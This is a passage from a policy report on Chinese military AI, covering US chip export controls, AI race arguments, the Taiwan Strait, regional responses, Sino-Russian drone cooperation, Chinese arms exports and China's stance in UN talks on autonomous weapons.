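In June 2026 a spokeswoman for China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls "under the pretext of national security" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). After the November rule, the Foreign Ministry complained of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States applies its laws to other countries' business (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

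Some American statements support the Chinese complaint. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the rule partly because it would protect America's lead in the race for superintelligence, which is a wider goal than keeping chips out of weapons.

Domestic politics probably influenced the timing. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, wrote on X that the rule was a response to the controversy around Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* quotes Chen Hong of East China Normal University, who similarly blamed domestic pressure and power struggles between departments for what he called a policy of "technological containment". Doshi belongs to the opposing American camp and Chen was speaking to a Party-owned newspaper, but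 they agree on this point.

The PLA's requests for banned chips show that the military danger is real, so calling it a "pretext" for export controls still goes too far. The United States seems to want both a weaker PLA and a lasting lead for its own companies. Because the same chips matter to both goals, a control meant to weaken the PLA will usually also help American companies stay ahead, and Chinese officials have no reason to believe assurances that this benefit is accidental.

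### Slower, or less tested?

Chip controls could make Chinese military AI safer by delaying it. The army couldn't hand its decisions to a large command model until it was able to train one. The delay would also give engineers time to find faults and diplomats time to agree on limits.

But testing also uses chips. Suppose a laboratory has 100 chips and uses 80 to train a model and 20 to test it in simulated battles. If export controls leave it with 70 and its deadline stays the same, the easiest way to free chips for training is to stop testing. The laboratory might also switch to Chinese chips, and rewriting its software for them could introduce errors. And if the controls convince Chinese leaders that they are falling further behind, they may want weapons sooner.

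The game shows why the overall effect is hard to predict. In the middle case, *c* = 0.75, China will be careful only if it thinks the chance of American care is better than one half. If controls reduce what China can gain by rushing alone from 3.5 to 3, the chance it needs falls to one quarter, which makes care easier to choose. If they instead make China more afraid of being the only careful state, lowering its score for that outcome from 1 to 0.5, the chance it needs rises to three quarters. If both happen, the effects cancel out and the chance it needs is one half again. These numbers are also invented, but they show that a control can slow China's technology and still make China less willing to wait.

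Public evidence doesn't show which effect is larger. Outsiders know that PLA units order prototypes with short deadlines, but not how many hours of testing each prototype gets or whether that number fell after 2022. CSET recommended restricting the PLA's access to chips and also avoiding an arms race, but didn't show that it's possible to do both.

Chip export controls probably affect some systems more than others. A "battle brain" might need a very large model, so a chip shortage could delay it for years. Software that recognises ships from a small drone can run on a cheap chip and needs far less training. The controls may therefore do least to slow the armed drones and boats most likely to cause an accident at sea.

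### Is racing necessary?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a strong case for competing. No authority above states protects them, so each must rely on its own strength. The paper calls adopting AI weapons, and carefully putting AI into command and control, "increasingly essential" for military strength. On this view, however responsible a navy had been, it would lose if it took an hour to identify a missile launcher and its opponent took a minute.

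But they don't want an unlimited race. They expect that if one state tried to gain complete dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and think fear of it could deter each side from trying, as fear of retaliation deters nuclear attack. This stability seems risky, because Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons.

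The argument gives a state good reason to acquire military AI, but not to skip the tests, because a launcher detector that fails in wet weather doesn't help a navy when it rains. Faster deployment helps only until the harm from extra failures outweighs the benefit of the time saved. That point comes sooner for a system that can start a war than for one that orders spare parts.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. The case for racing assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, but rivals who believe this too have strong reason to steal the technology or attack the project before it is finished. The leader would lose its lead if the theft worked and risk a war if it didn't. A race would also leave less time to learn how to control the system. The argument depends on superintelligence being decisive, so it applies poorly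 to ordinary military AI, such as better sonar software for the PLA, which no state would risk a nuclear war to stop.

One of their examples shows how a cautious government could still decide to race. Suppose the United States thinks that building a superintelligent system carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers equally disastrous. It will then build the system, because 10 per cent is the lower risk. If better intelligence reduced the estimate for China to 5 per cent, the same government would hold back. A country that overestimates its rival's progress can therefore take a risk it could have avoided.

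In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, raises the different objection that a lead doesn't last. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and argues that it makes no sense to give up lasting safety for such a brief advantage. His figures concern civilian models, and a short lead could still matter if a war broke out during it. But armed forces usually need years to put a new model into use, so they could often test it properly in that time. Good tests might even speed up adoption, since *PLA Daily* has complained about troops who don't trust their new equipment.

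### Whose race is it?

Rendall and colleagues say that a belief in an AI race has taken hold in the United States. They cite the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach human-level AI first. They also quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, Americans who cite Chinese ambitions as a reason to hurry may themselves be starting a race with China.

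Companies also have an interest in this story. Abiri points out that OpenAI warned the US government in a 2025 submission of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and that technology companies prefer freedom to accountability. The warning may be true, but a company that wants fewer rules has a reason to give it even if it is false.

For military AI, however, Chinese leaders also talk of a race. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi saw a chance to overtake competitors as early as 2017, and Xi has repeatedly told the PLA to speed up. They were talking about drones and command systems, while Rendall and colleagues were discussing AI that might outthink everybody. China may well be racing to develop drones and command systems without racing to build that kind of AI.

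Evidence that the PLA wants better targeting software is a reason to improve American defences against such software, but a poor reason to drop safety rules for civilian AI laboratories, because those rules have little effect on how well an American destroyer can defend itself.

### Why rivals keep safety research secret

Each country would benefit if the other's weapons had fewer accidents, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing them. But much of this research is also useful for fighting. If American engineers found that a certain painted pattern made their software mistake a missile launcher for a bus, a warning would help Chinese engineers who use similar software, but it would also show the PLA how to disguise its launchers from American weapons.

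Test results are just as sensitive. An air force that published how often its drones lose their targets in heavy rain would tell its enemy when to move. Sharing a safety fix can also help the other side fight. A method that stops a drone swarm from scattering when jammed would prevent accidents, but it would also make the other side's swarm harder to defeat.

Sharing safety research can encourage haste by making it less dangerous. In the game, a state that expects to lose 1.5 from accidents will be careful whatever its rival does, but if the rival's research reduces that loss to 0.25, the state will rush regardless of the rival's choice. Each weapon would cause fewer accidents, but there might be many more weapons, so a government might reasonably prefer to keep a good safety method to itself.

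Fear of spies adds to the secrecy. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, and that a spy who copied a trained model's weights could steal years of work at once. CSET found that experts in China also feared their advances would spread abroad and had taken steps to keep technology from reaching the United States. American law can also treat giving technical data to a Chinese engineer as an export that needs a licence.

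States have sometimes shared safety ideas anyway. In 1962 a Pentagon official publicly described the coded locks that the United States was putting on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt them. The idea was fairly easy to share because knowing that a lock exists doesn't help anyone open it. The best candidates for sharing in military AI are also ideas that wouldn't help an adversary, such as common definitions, ways of recording accidents and general testing methods that leave out results from real weapons. Sharing a rule to label intelligence reports written with AI, like the one about the Chinese ship, would reveal nothing about a weapon.

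## What does China's military AI mean for Asian states, Russia and arms buyers?

Taiwan has more reason than anywhere else to worry about Chinese military AI. Beijing claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force, though an invasion would have to cross a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Japan and India also plan their forces with China in mind. Russia offers China battlefield experience in return for technology, and Pakistan has already used Chinese weapons in combat.

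### A blockade or a landing

In December 2025 the PLA rehearsed something close to a blockade of Taiwan. *China-Taiwan Special Report, December 31, 2025* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, counts 201 flights. Of these, 125 crossed the median line, the unofficial boundary down the middle of the strait. Warships north of the island probably practised closing Keelung, the main port near Taipei.

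Enforcing a blockade takes a lot of surveillance, which AI does well. Drones could film every ship approaching Keelung while software compared its appearance with its declared name and course, then proposed which Chinese vessel should intercept it. Engineers at PLA unit 92116 have simulated a drone swarm in a blockade. According to South China Morning Post's *PLA mulls drone-only island blockade while US plans drone-only intervention*, they called blockades a "typical application scenario" for such swarms. A simulation does not settle how a real swarm would respond to a merchant captain who refused to stop.

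PLA researchers have suggested uncrewed systems for almost every stage of a landing. ISW's *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) collects proposals from Chinese journals for boats that clear mines and beach obstacles, ship-launched swarms that attack the defenders, and an amphibious robot for fighting in city streets. The PLA is also testing large drones that could fly supplies to a beachhead. ISW expects the PLA to use swarms to exhaust Taiwan's air defences so that Chinese missiles get through. Chinese state television says one launcher of the PLA's "Atlas" system can fire 48 drones. If a battery had 32 interceptors ready, two launchers could fire 96 drones at it, three for each interceptor.

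Commanding a landing would be harder than launching the drones. PLA doctrine calls for troops to land both on the beaches and, by air, behind them, so losing a few transport ships might make the original plan useless. Software could quickly work out which surviving ships should carry which troops, but it would have to do so despite broken radio links and after training mostly on simulated landings.

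ISW thinks the PLA may be preparing for the wrong kind of drone war. In Ukraine, cheap drones that pilots steer by video dominate the battlefield, and swarms have played little part. The PLA prefers swarms and large, sophisticated aircraft, and few officers will question official policy while Xi is purging the high command. ISW's *China-Taiwan Update, August 25, 2026* (2026) cites some newer evidence against this view, a *PLA Daily* article that called cheap drones the "spear" of modern conflict. The evidence would be more convincing if ordinary brigades got companies of drone pilots, one of the signs ISW is watching for.

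### Taiwan's answer

Taiwan wants large numbers of cheap drones. Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes US$6.6 billion special budget for domestic drones* (2026) reports that the cabinet proposed NT$210 billion for domestically made drones in June 2026, after opposition parties cut the money from an earlier bill. Parliament has since passed a NT$240 billion (about US$7.4 billion) drone bill. The Straits Times' *Sea drone makers compete in Taiwan for soaring investment* reports that the military wants more than 1,400 coastal surveillance drones, over 200,000 attack drones and 1,320 uncrewed boats for one-way attacks.

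On 1 July Taiwan put its shore-based anti-ship missiles, coastal radars and uncrewed boats under one headquarters, the Littoral Combat Command. A drone could then find a landing ship, a truck hidden inland could fire a missile at it, and explosive boats could attack any ships still afloat. ISW's *China-Taiwan Update, July 31, 2026* (2026) notes that Ukraine used drones and missiles to force Russian warships out of Sevastopol. It also judges that the Chinese fleet is better defended against missiles than against small drones.

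Most of these weapons are still planned or on order, but Taiwan already uses some drones in training. In live-fire drills on 27 August 2026, it used them to find targets for its artillery, according to ISW's *China-Taiwan Update, September 1, 2026* (2026).

Taiwan expects China to attack its communications. UA.News' *Taiwan to buy 292 V-BAT reconnaissance drones from Shield AI* reports that the navy plans to buy 280 of the American drones, partly so that its forces can keep operating if China disrupts their command structure. Taiwanese officials also want AI that lets drones navigate and make decisions under jamming, according to Eurasia Review's *Taiwan To Acquire, Develop Drones To Strengthen Defense, Boost Exports*. The reported plans do not specify whether an uncrewed explosive boat that lost contact with its operator could choose a new target itself, and a country facing invasion would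 be tempted to allow it.

### More machines, more encounters

The attack drones would mostly stay in storage until a war, so they are unlikely to cause many accidents in peacetime. Surveillance drones and patrol boats are more of a worry because they go out every day. If ten Chinese and ten Taiwanese craft share a stretch of sea, there are 100 pairs that could collide or misread each other. With a hundred craft on each side, there are 10,000 such pairs, though most of them will never meet.

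It is also hard to tell a small uncrewed boat that patrols with a camera from one full of explosives. Once Taiwan has 1,320 explosive boats, a Chinese captain who sees a fast boat approaching at night will have good reason to shoot first.

Chinese coastguard ships have operated persistently east of Taiwan since 1 June 2026, according to ISW, and have broadcast instructions to merchant ships. Beijing suspended its official channel with Taipei in 2016, so neither side has a routine way to tell the other that a boat has malfunctioned.

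### Japan and India

Japan names China as its reason for buying drones. Its 2026 defence white paper calls China "the greatest strategic challenge", according to Defense News' *Japan's 2026 defense white paper highlights new era of crisis in Indo-Pacific* (2026). In its digest, Japan Ministry of Defense (2026) warns that countries are quickly preparing for "new ways of warfare", such as the mass use of uncrewed equipment. The ministry has budgeted ¥100.1 billion for uncrewed equipment in the 2026 financial year, according to its *Direction of Defense Capability Transformation (2)* (2026). The money is meant to build SHIELD, a coastal defence that combines air, surface and underwater drones. SHIELD is still mostly a plan, because Japan is still buying and testing much of the equipment.

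Indian officials are more guarded and often say "northern borders" instead of naming China. But the Takshashila Institution, a private research centre, calls the PLA's intelligentization India's primary security challenge. India has also had to prepare for Pakistan.

Unlike Japan, India has recently used automated command software in combat. Its army's Akashteer network combines data from many radars and helps assign air-defence weapons to targets. After the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, the Indian government claimed in a press release that Akashteer had stopped every incoming projectile. No independent count supports this claim, and air defences seldom stop everything. But the network was clearly used in the fighting, and it shows how an army can automate much of its air defence without buying an autonomous weapon in the usual sense.

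Japan has set clearer rules on human control than India. In June 2025 its defence ministry issued guidelines for research and development of equipment that uses AI. Officials sort projects by risk, and high-risk projects need a legal and policy review. The ministry will not develop lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. India's armed forces adopted a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in October 2024. Its five principles are reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. Human control is not among them, although testers could treat it as part of safety. India has also opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

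Both documents mainly help officials decide what to build or accept. A Japanese captain near Taiwan or an Indian battery commander in the Himalayas would need rules on how carefully to check a target when a drone might be seconds away, and such rules are usually secret.

### What Russia gives and gets

Russia has been fighting a large war with heavy use of drones since 2022, and the PLA wants to learn from it. About 200 Russian soldiers trained in China in late 2025, mainly on drones, according to a Reuters investigation in the Taipei Times (2026). The investigation is based on information from three European intelligence agencies and on documents that include an agreement of 2 July 2025, under which hundreds of Chinese troops would also train in Russia. The agencies said some of the Russians later fought in Ukraine. China's foreign ministry replied that its position on the war was "objective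 and impartial".

The reported courses taught soldiers to fly drones, use them to correct mortar fire, and bring them down with jammers and nets. None of this needs AI, but the training could help the PLA learn how its own more automated systems would perform under jamming.

Russia and China have also discussed military AI directly. The Insider's *Shooting Starlink* is based on leaked slides from a secret forum they held in Guangzhou in November 2023. Li Rong, of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, proposed that the two countries cooperate on loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it. China makes 160 types but has almost no combat experience with them. Russia would provide battlefield data, China would provide AI and mass production, and together they would develop autonomous swarms. The slides show that a PLA researcher made the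 offer, but not that Russia accepted it.

The Insider cites Russia's V2U attack drone as a result of such cooperation. Ukrainian military intelligence says the drone contains Chinese AI modules, and in 2025 it identified the main one as a small Chinese computer with a processor from the American company Nvidia. This is evidence that China supplied hardware, but Russian engineers may have written the targeting software. T2COM (2025), a paper from the US Army's training command, cites a broader claim by Ukraine's foreign intelligence service that Chinese companies also supply AI software. Ukraine has good access to captured drones, but it also wants other governments to punish those companies.

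Kyiv Independent's *New report tracks how Russia helps China build better drones* reports that Russian and Chinese researchers wrote 86 papers together on drones and other uncrewed systems between 2022 and 2026, compared with 36 between 2009 and 2021. Evgeny Neretin of the Moscow Aviation Institute worked on algorithms for autonomous drone combat with researchers tied to Chinese defence laboratories, which also funded the work. Later papers covered how to keep several drones in formation while they track targets. A drone swarm would need such algorithms, but none of these papers shows that either army has a swarm in service.

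China has also bought Russian help with command systems. The Insider's *Documents confirm Russia is helping China develop a system* reports that Russia's arms exporter shipped nearly 400 pounds of documents to Beijing for an automated system that manages landing operations. The PLA could use the system in an invasion of Taiwan. But "automated" may only mean that computers pass orders and positions between units, as they have for decades without machine learning.

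China's partnership with Russia has limits. *A Marriage of Convenience* (Maggard, 2026), a study for the American investigative group C4ADS, found that Beijing seems to hold back when cooperation doesn't serve its own technological ambitions, and that it needs Western markets more than it needs Russia. Most of the benefit to the PLA may come from studying Russia's failures, which it can do without losses of its own.

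### What Chinese exporters sell

China has sold armed drones widely, but few buyers are known to have received a weapon that chooses its own targets. China delivered about 280 combat drones to 17 countries in the decade to early 2023, according to SIPRI's arms-transfer data. Most were Wing Loong or CH-series aircraft, and customers included Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Iraq and Nigeria. These drones can fly a route by themselves, but an operator normally picks the target and fires the missile.

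Chinese drones sold abroad can do a lot of harm. In January 2020 a missile killed 26 cadets at a military academy in Tripoli, Libya. BBC journalists concluded that it was fired from a Chinese-made Wing Loong II drone operated by the UAE. A person probably approved the strike, so human control over a weapon doesn't guarantee a lawful target. China also had no obvious way to stop the UAE from using the drone in Libya's civil war.

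The boldest claims of autonomy concern a much smaller machine, the Blowfish A2, an armed helicopter drone from the Chinese company Ziyan. Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) highlights the company's claim that the drone could carry out precision strikes autonomously. Ziyan reportedly sold it to the UAE. In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, accused Chinese manufacturers of selling drones that they advertised as fully autonomous. There is no confirmed case of a Blowfish finding and killing somebody without an operator's approval, and marketing material is poor evidence of a weapon's limits.

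China doesn't mention autonomy in its published principles for arms exports. Under those principles, a sale should serve the buyer's legitimate self-defence, avoid harming peace and stability, and not interfere in the buyer's internal affairs. Since 2023 China has also restricted exports of some drones and parts, and has banned the export of civilian drones for military purposes. The ban doesn't limit the autonomy of military drones. Individual contracts might contain stricter conditions, but they are rarely public. There is also no well-documented foreign sale of an AI command system like the one Norinco advertises.

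### Pakistan's four-day test

Pakistan is China's most important arms customer. China supplied 81 per cent of Pakistan's arms imports between 2020 and 2024, according to SIPRI. Pakistan used Chinese J-10C fighters, PL-15 missiles and air-defence systems when it fought India from 7 to 10 May 2025. American officials told Reuters that Pakistani J-10s had shot down at least two Indian aircraft. India later admitted losing some aircraft but did not say how many.

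This was a success for Chinese sensors and missiles, but it is little evidence of what Chinese AI can do. A pilot chooses the PL-15's target, and near the end of its flight the missile steers itself towards the aircraft with its own radar, as air-to-air missiles have done for decades. Pakistani officials also told Reuters that they had linked aircraft and radars so that a pilot could use data from elsewhere in the network. Such a network could later supply data to an AI system, but there is no public evidence that software chose the targets in May 2025. India said that many of the small drones Pakistan sent across the border were Turkish.

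In July 2025 an Indian general, Rahul Singh, said China had given Pakistan live information about Indian forces during the fighting. Pakistan denied having outside help. If he was right, Chinese analysts may have used AI to sort satellite images, but he offered no public evidence that they did.

AI played a clearer role in the propaganda. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission reported in November 2025 that China had used fake accounts to spread AI-generated and video-game images of wrecked Rafales, the French fighters that India flies, to promote its own aircraft. The claim came from French intelligence, and France had its own sales to protect, but the alleged motive is plausible because China wants to export fighters.

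### Outside a US–China agreement

The fighting stopped on 10 May after Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and their missiles can reach each other's cities in minutes. If they let software decide faster how to respond to a drone attack, such a call might come too late. A promise between Beijing and Washington would not slow that software down.

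A US-China agreement would also leave out Taiwan, because Beijing rejects any arrangement that treats Taipei as a government. The agreement might stop American and Chinese destroyers from misreading each other, but Taiwanese and Chinese drones would still encounter each other nearby without any rules. Japan does have its own military hotline with China, which opened in 2023. Russia would not be required to keep a person in control of a drone just because the drone's computer came from China.

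China could, by itself, refuse to export weapons that attack without an operator's approval, or lock that mode off before delivery. A skilled buyer might be able to unlock it, and a buyer unwilling to accept these limits could buy from Turkey instead.

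## Which international limits on military AI has China accepted?

No treaty specifically limits military AI, so neither China nor the United States has accepted a binding rule of that kind. Both agree that the existing laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, apply to AI weapons. China has also endorsed a few non-binding principles, and since 2018 it has offered to ban one type of autonomous weapon. It defines that type so narrowly that the ban would still allow almost everything the PLA is known to want.

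### What China has said since 2021

Most talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

In December 2021 China gave the other members its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*. China asked countries to keep weapons under human control, make sure people can suspend them at any time, and avoid the premature use of technology that could do serious harm. It also asked major countries to stop seeking "absolute military advantage". These requests are sensible, but the paper did not define human control or propose a way to check compliance. China's 2023 initiative also left human control undefined.

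China was more specific in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). It divided these weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should ban, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate.

China's latest arms control white paper, the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), is vaguer still. Its passage on military AI repeats the call for human control but omits the 2022 categories and does not call for a binding treaty. A few pages earlier, the paper describes a legally binding agreement as the "fundamental solution" to an arms race in space. China and Russia have promoted a draft space treaty since 2008, so the lack of a similar call on AI is unlikely to be an oversight.

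In the white paper, China says the purpose of human control is "to prevent unauthorized actions". That is a narrower aim than protecting civilians, because authorized attacks can still kill them. China also denies taking part in an AI arms race, but says in the same sentence that it "advances its military intelligence". "Intelligence" here is probably a poor translation of "intelligentization".

On 15 June 2026 Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, spoke in Geneva at a meeting that *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls the first on military AI under UN auspices. According to an English summary, Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), he called military AI an irreversible trend and said that all relevant weapons should remain under human control "at all times". The word "relevant" leaves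 China free to decide which weapons it means. Read literally, "at all times" would rule out a drone that keeps hunting for targets after jamming cuts its radio link, but a summary is weak evidence for such a strict reading.

### Five tests for an unacceptable weapon

China's 2022 paper lists five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon and proposes a ban on weapons that have all five. One of the five is that the weapon cannot be stopped once it is launched. Suppose an officer sends a loitering drone to search a stretch of coast for missile launchers, and it picks one and dives at it without asking anyone. The ban would not cover this drone if the officer can recall it until the last few seconds.

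| Characteristic in China's paper | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|
| Lethality: enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy: no human intervention or control during the entire task | No, because the officer can intervene |
| Impossible to terminate: nobody can stop it once it has started | No, because he can recall it |
| Indiscriminate killing: it attacks regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, because it looks for launchers |
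| Evolution: it learns by itself and gains abilities beyond what people expected | No, because its software doesn't change in flight |

The drone has only one of the five characteristics, so the ban would not cover it, even though it meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. That would remain true even if poor software made it mistake a bus for a launcher, because China's fourth test concerns weapons that aren't designed to distinguish between targets.

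If the manufacturer removed the recall function and nobody could influence the drone after launch, it would have three of the characteristics but still not be "unacceptable". The ban would cover it only if it also attacked anything it met and taught itself new abilities during the mission. An army would be unlikely to want such a weapon, since it might attack the soldiers who launched it.

Five yes-or-no tests have 32 possible combinations of results, and China's ban would apply to only one of them. That combination must be among the rarest in real weapons.

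China's definition of an "acceptable" weapon is much stricter. Such a weapon must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the laws of war. The drone arguably meets this definition if it has a recall function and its link works. Without the recall function, it is neither acceptable nor unacceptable. China's paper does not explain how the law should treat weapons that fit neither category, which could include most of the autonomous weapons that worry other governments. China wants each country to decide on its own safety measures even for acceptable weapons.

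In the paper, China limits the discussion to weapons platforms that carry a lethal payload. This excludes decision-support systems that propose targets, such as the American Maven, and would also exclude surveillance drones, even highly autonomous ones.

China also suggested modelling its ban on the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids states to use or transfer such lasers but not to develop or keep them. Such a ban would let the PLA build and store even a weapon with all five characteristics. This fits China's earlier position. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed China among the states that wanted new law on autonomous weapons, but marked it "on use only".

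### Two more years in Geneva

In 2019, China, the United States and Russia joined the CCW's other members in adopting eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons by consensus. The principles include keeping humans responsible for decisions to use a weapon, but they are not legally binding. The CCW's 2021 Review Conference failed to open negotiations on a treaty, and the United States had proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead. China was not the main obstacle to a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch, which held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for the failure.

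On 5 September 2026 the CCW's expert group agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, as AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The text needed the agreement of all 128 members, including China. The group's drafts in 2025 had described an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. If the final text kept that description, China has accepted a definition that includes loitering drones, though defining a weapon is only a first step towards banning it.

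The next Review Conference met from 16 to 20 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day because it objected to observers, such as the European Union and campaign groups, joining the debate. International Business Times' *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Washington wanted to spend five years drafting non-binding guidelines.

The members reached a compromise early on 21 November, after negotiating all night. The expert group now has two years to produce an "instrument", which may or may not be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations rejected the word "negotiate". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement"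 that keeps a binding treaty possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that states had missed the chance to begin treaty negotiations at once.

China's part in these talks is harder to establish. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian article based on a report in *The Guardian*, lists China among the states that voiced support or willingness for a new protocol. That could mean anything from a speech in favour of a treaty to a promise not to object. China also risked little by saying so, since Russia was certain to resist at the conference. The article is unreliable on at least one other point, because it counts France and Germany among the opponents of binding rules, while NPR, as quoted by International Business Times, counts them among the supporters.

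Conference president Julien Thöni said the next two years should clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate. China has supported dividing weapons into these two categories since 2022, and the argument will be about which weapons belong in each.

### Votes at the General Assembly

UN General Assembly resolutions on these subjects are non-binding and pass by majority vote, so no single government can block them. China has usually abstained on those about autonomous weapons. It abstained on the first, which passed in December 2023, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The United States voted for that resolution.

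By December 2025 the American position had changed, and the United States voted against all three main resolutions on military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China abstained on one, which asked the CCW's members to finish their work on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations". Another set up the Geneva meeting where Shen later spoke. China probably voted for that resolution, since it was not among the five states that opposed it or the five that abstained.

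The third resolution demanded human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The UN's summary lists the nine states that voted against it, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France. China was the only permanent member of the Security Council that did not vote against it, but it may have been among the 44 states that abstained, which the summary does not list.

In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a call to negotiate rules for autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that 163 states voted for it. The United States was one of five that voted against it, and China was one of nine that abstained. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, told the newspaper that China has maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". While Russia and the United States block binding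 rules, China can keep its options open and avoid most of the blame.

### Agreements outside the UN

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, China and the United States both endorsed a short "call to action" for states to use military AI responsibly.

The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", which called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. About 60 states endorsed it, including the United States, but China did not. Two months later Xi accepted a similar principle in his statement with President Biden, so the blueprint's content was probably not the main obstacle. China may have preferred to make that promise directly to the United States rather than in a document written by American allies.

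The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its final document, and neither China nor the United States did.

The United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the 2023 summit. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China had not. Much of it resembles China's 2021 paper. For example, the United States called for trained operators and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly. An early version had a sentence on human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States removed it before other countries endorsed the declaration.

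The table sets the two records side by side. Votes are in the order for, against, abstaining.

| Instrument | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| CCW guiding principles, 2019 (non-binding) | Accepted | Accepted |
| CCW Review Conference, 2021 | Wanted a ban on use only | Opposed binding rules and proposed a code of conduct |
| CCW Review Conference, 2026 (two-year mandate) | Accepted; reportedly open to a new protocol | Accepted; opposed binding rules |
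| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, Dec 2023 (152–4–11) | Abstained | For |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, Dec 2025 (164–6–7) | Abstained | Against |
| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, Oct 2026 (163–5–9) | Abstained | Against |
| UN resolution on military AI, Dec 2025 (167–5–5) | Probably for | Against |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, Dec 2025 (118–9–44) | Did not vote against | Against |
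| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Did not endorse | Wrote it |

The US position has changed more than China's. In 2023 and 2024 the United States endorsed voluntary rules on military AI and promoted its own, but since 2025 it has voted against even non-binding UN resolutions on the subject. China has consistently praised regulation in general while avoiding most specific commitments.

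### China's reasons

China says that rules for military AI should come from the UN, where every country can take part. In the white paper, it objects to "discriminatory and exclusive" rules written by blocs of countries, and to using them as an excuse for sanctions. This explains why it would avoid an American declaration, but not why it abstained on UN resolutions that more than 150 countries supported. It may have abstained because it prefers the CCW, where it has a veto, to the General Assembly, where it can be outvoted.

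A second reason concerns technology. In 2021 China asked states to remove "man-made barriers" in science, meaning measures such as American chip controls. It has since sponsored General Assembly resolutions on the peaceful use of technology. Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, said that the Assembly had adopted three of these and urged states to lift excessive export controls. He set out China's principles for military AI in the same speech. The United States cites the PLA to justify its chip controls, but China could promise to keep a person in control of its drones without getting American chips in return.

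China also says that no country should use AI to seek "absolute" military advantage. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy is an obvious target of this principle, which would restrict the leader in a competition more than the follower. Nobody could verify compliance, because governments will seldom agree on when a defence becomes an absolute advantage.

China gave its most candid reason in the 2022 paper, where it argued that general prohibitions "may undermine the legitimate defense capabilities of countries". A government that expects to use autonomous weapons would naturally want a narrow ban, and the United States has a similar reason for opposing a binding one.

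### Is the ban too narrow to matter?

Critics say that China supports a ban because it would not have to give anything up. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an analysis that includes interviews with Chinese delegates, reports their charge that China sets an "extremely high threshold" for the technologies that a treaty could regulate. The example of the loitering drone shows that the critics are right about the text. The PLA could use almost any swarm it has described in public and still comply with the ban.

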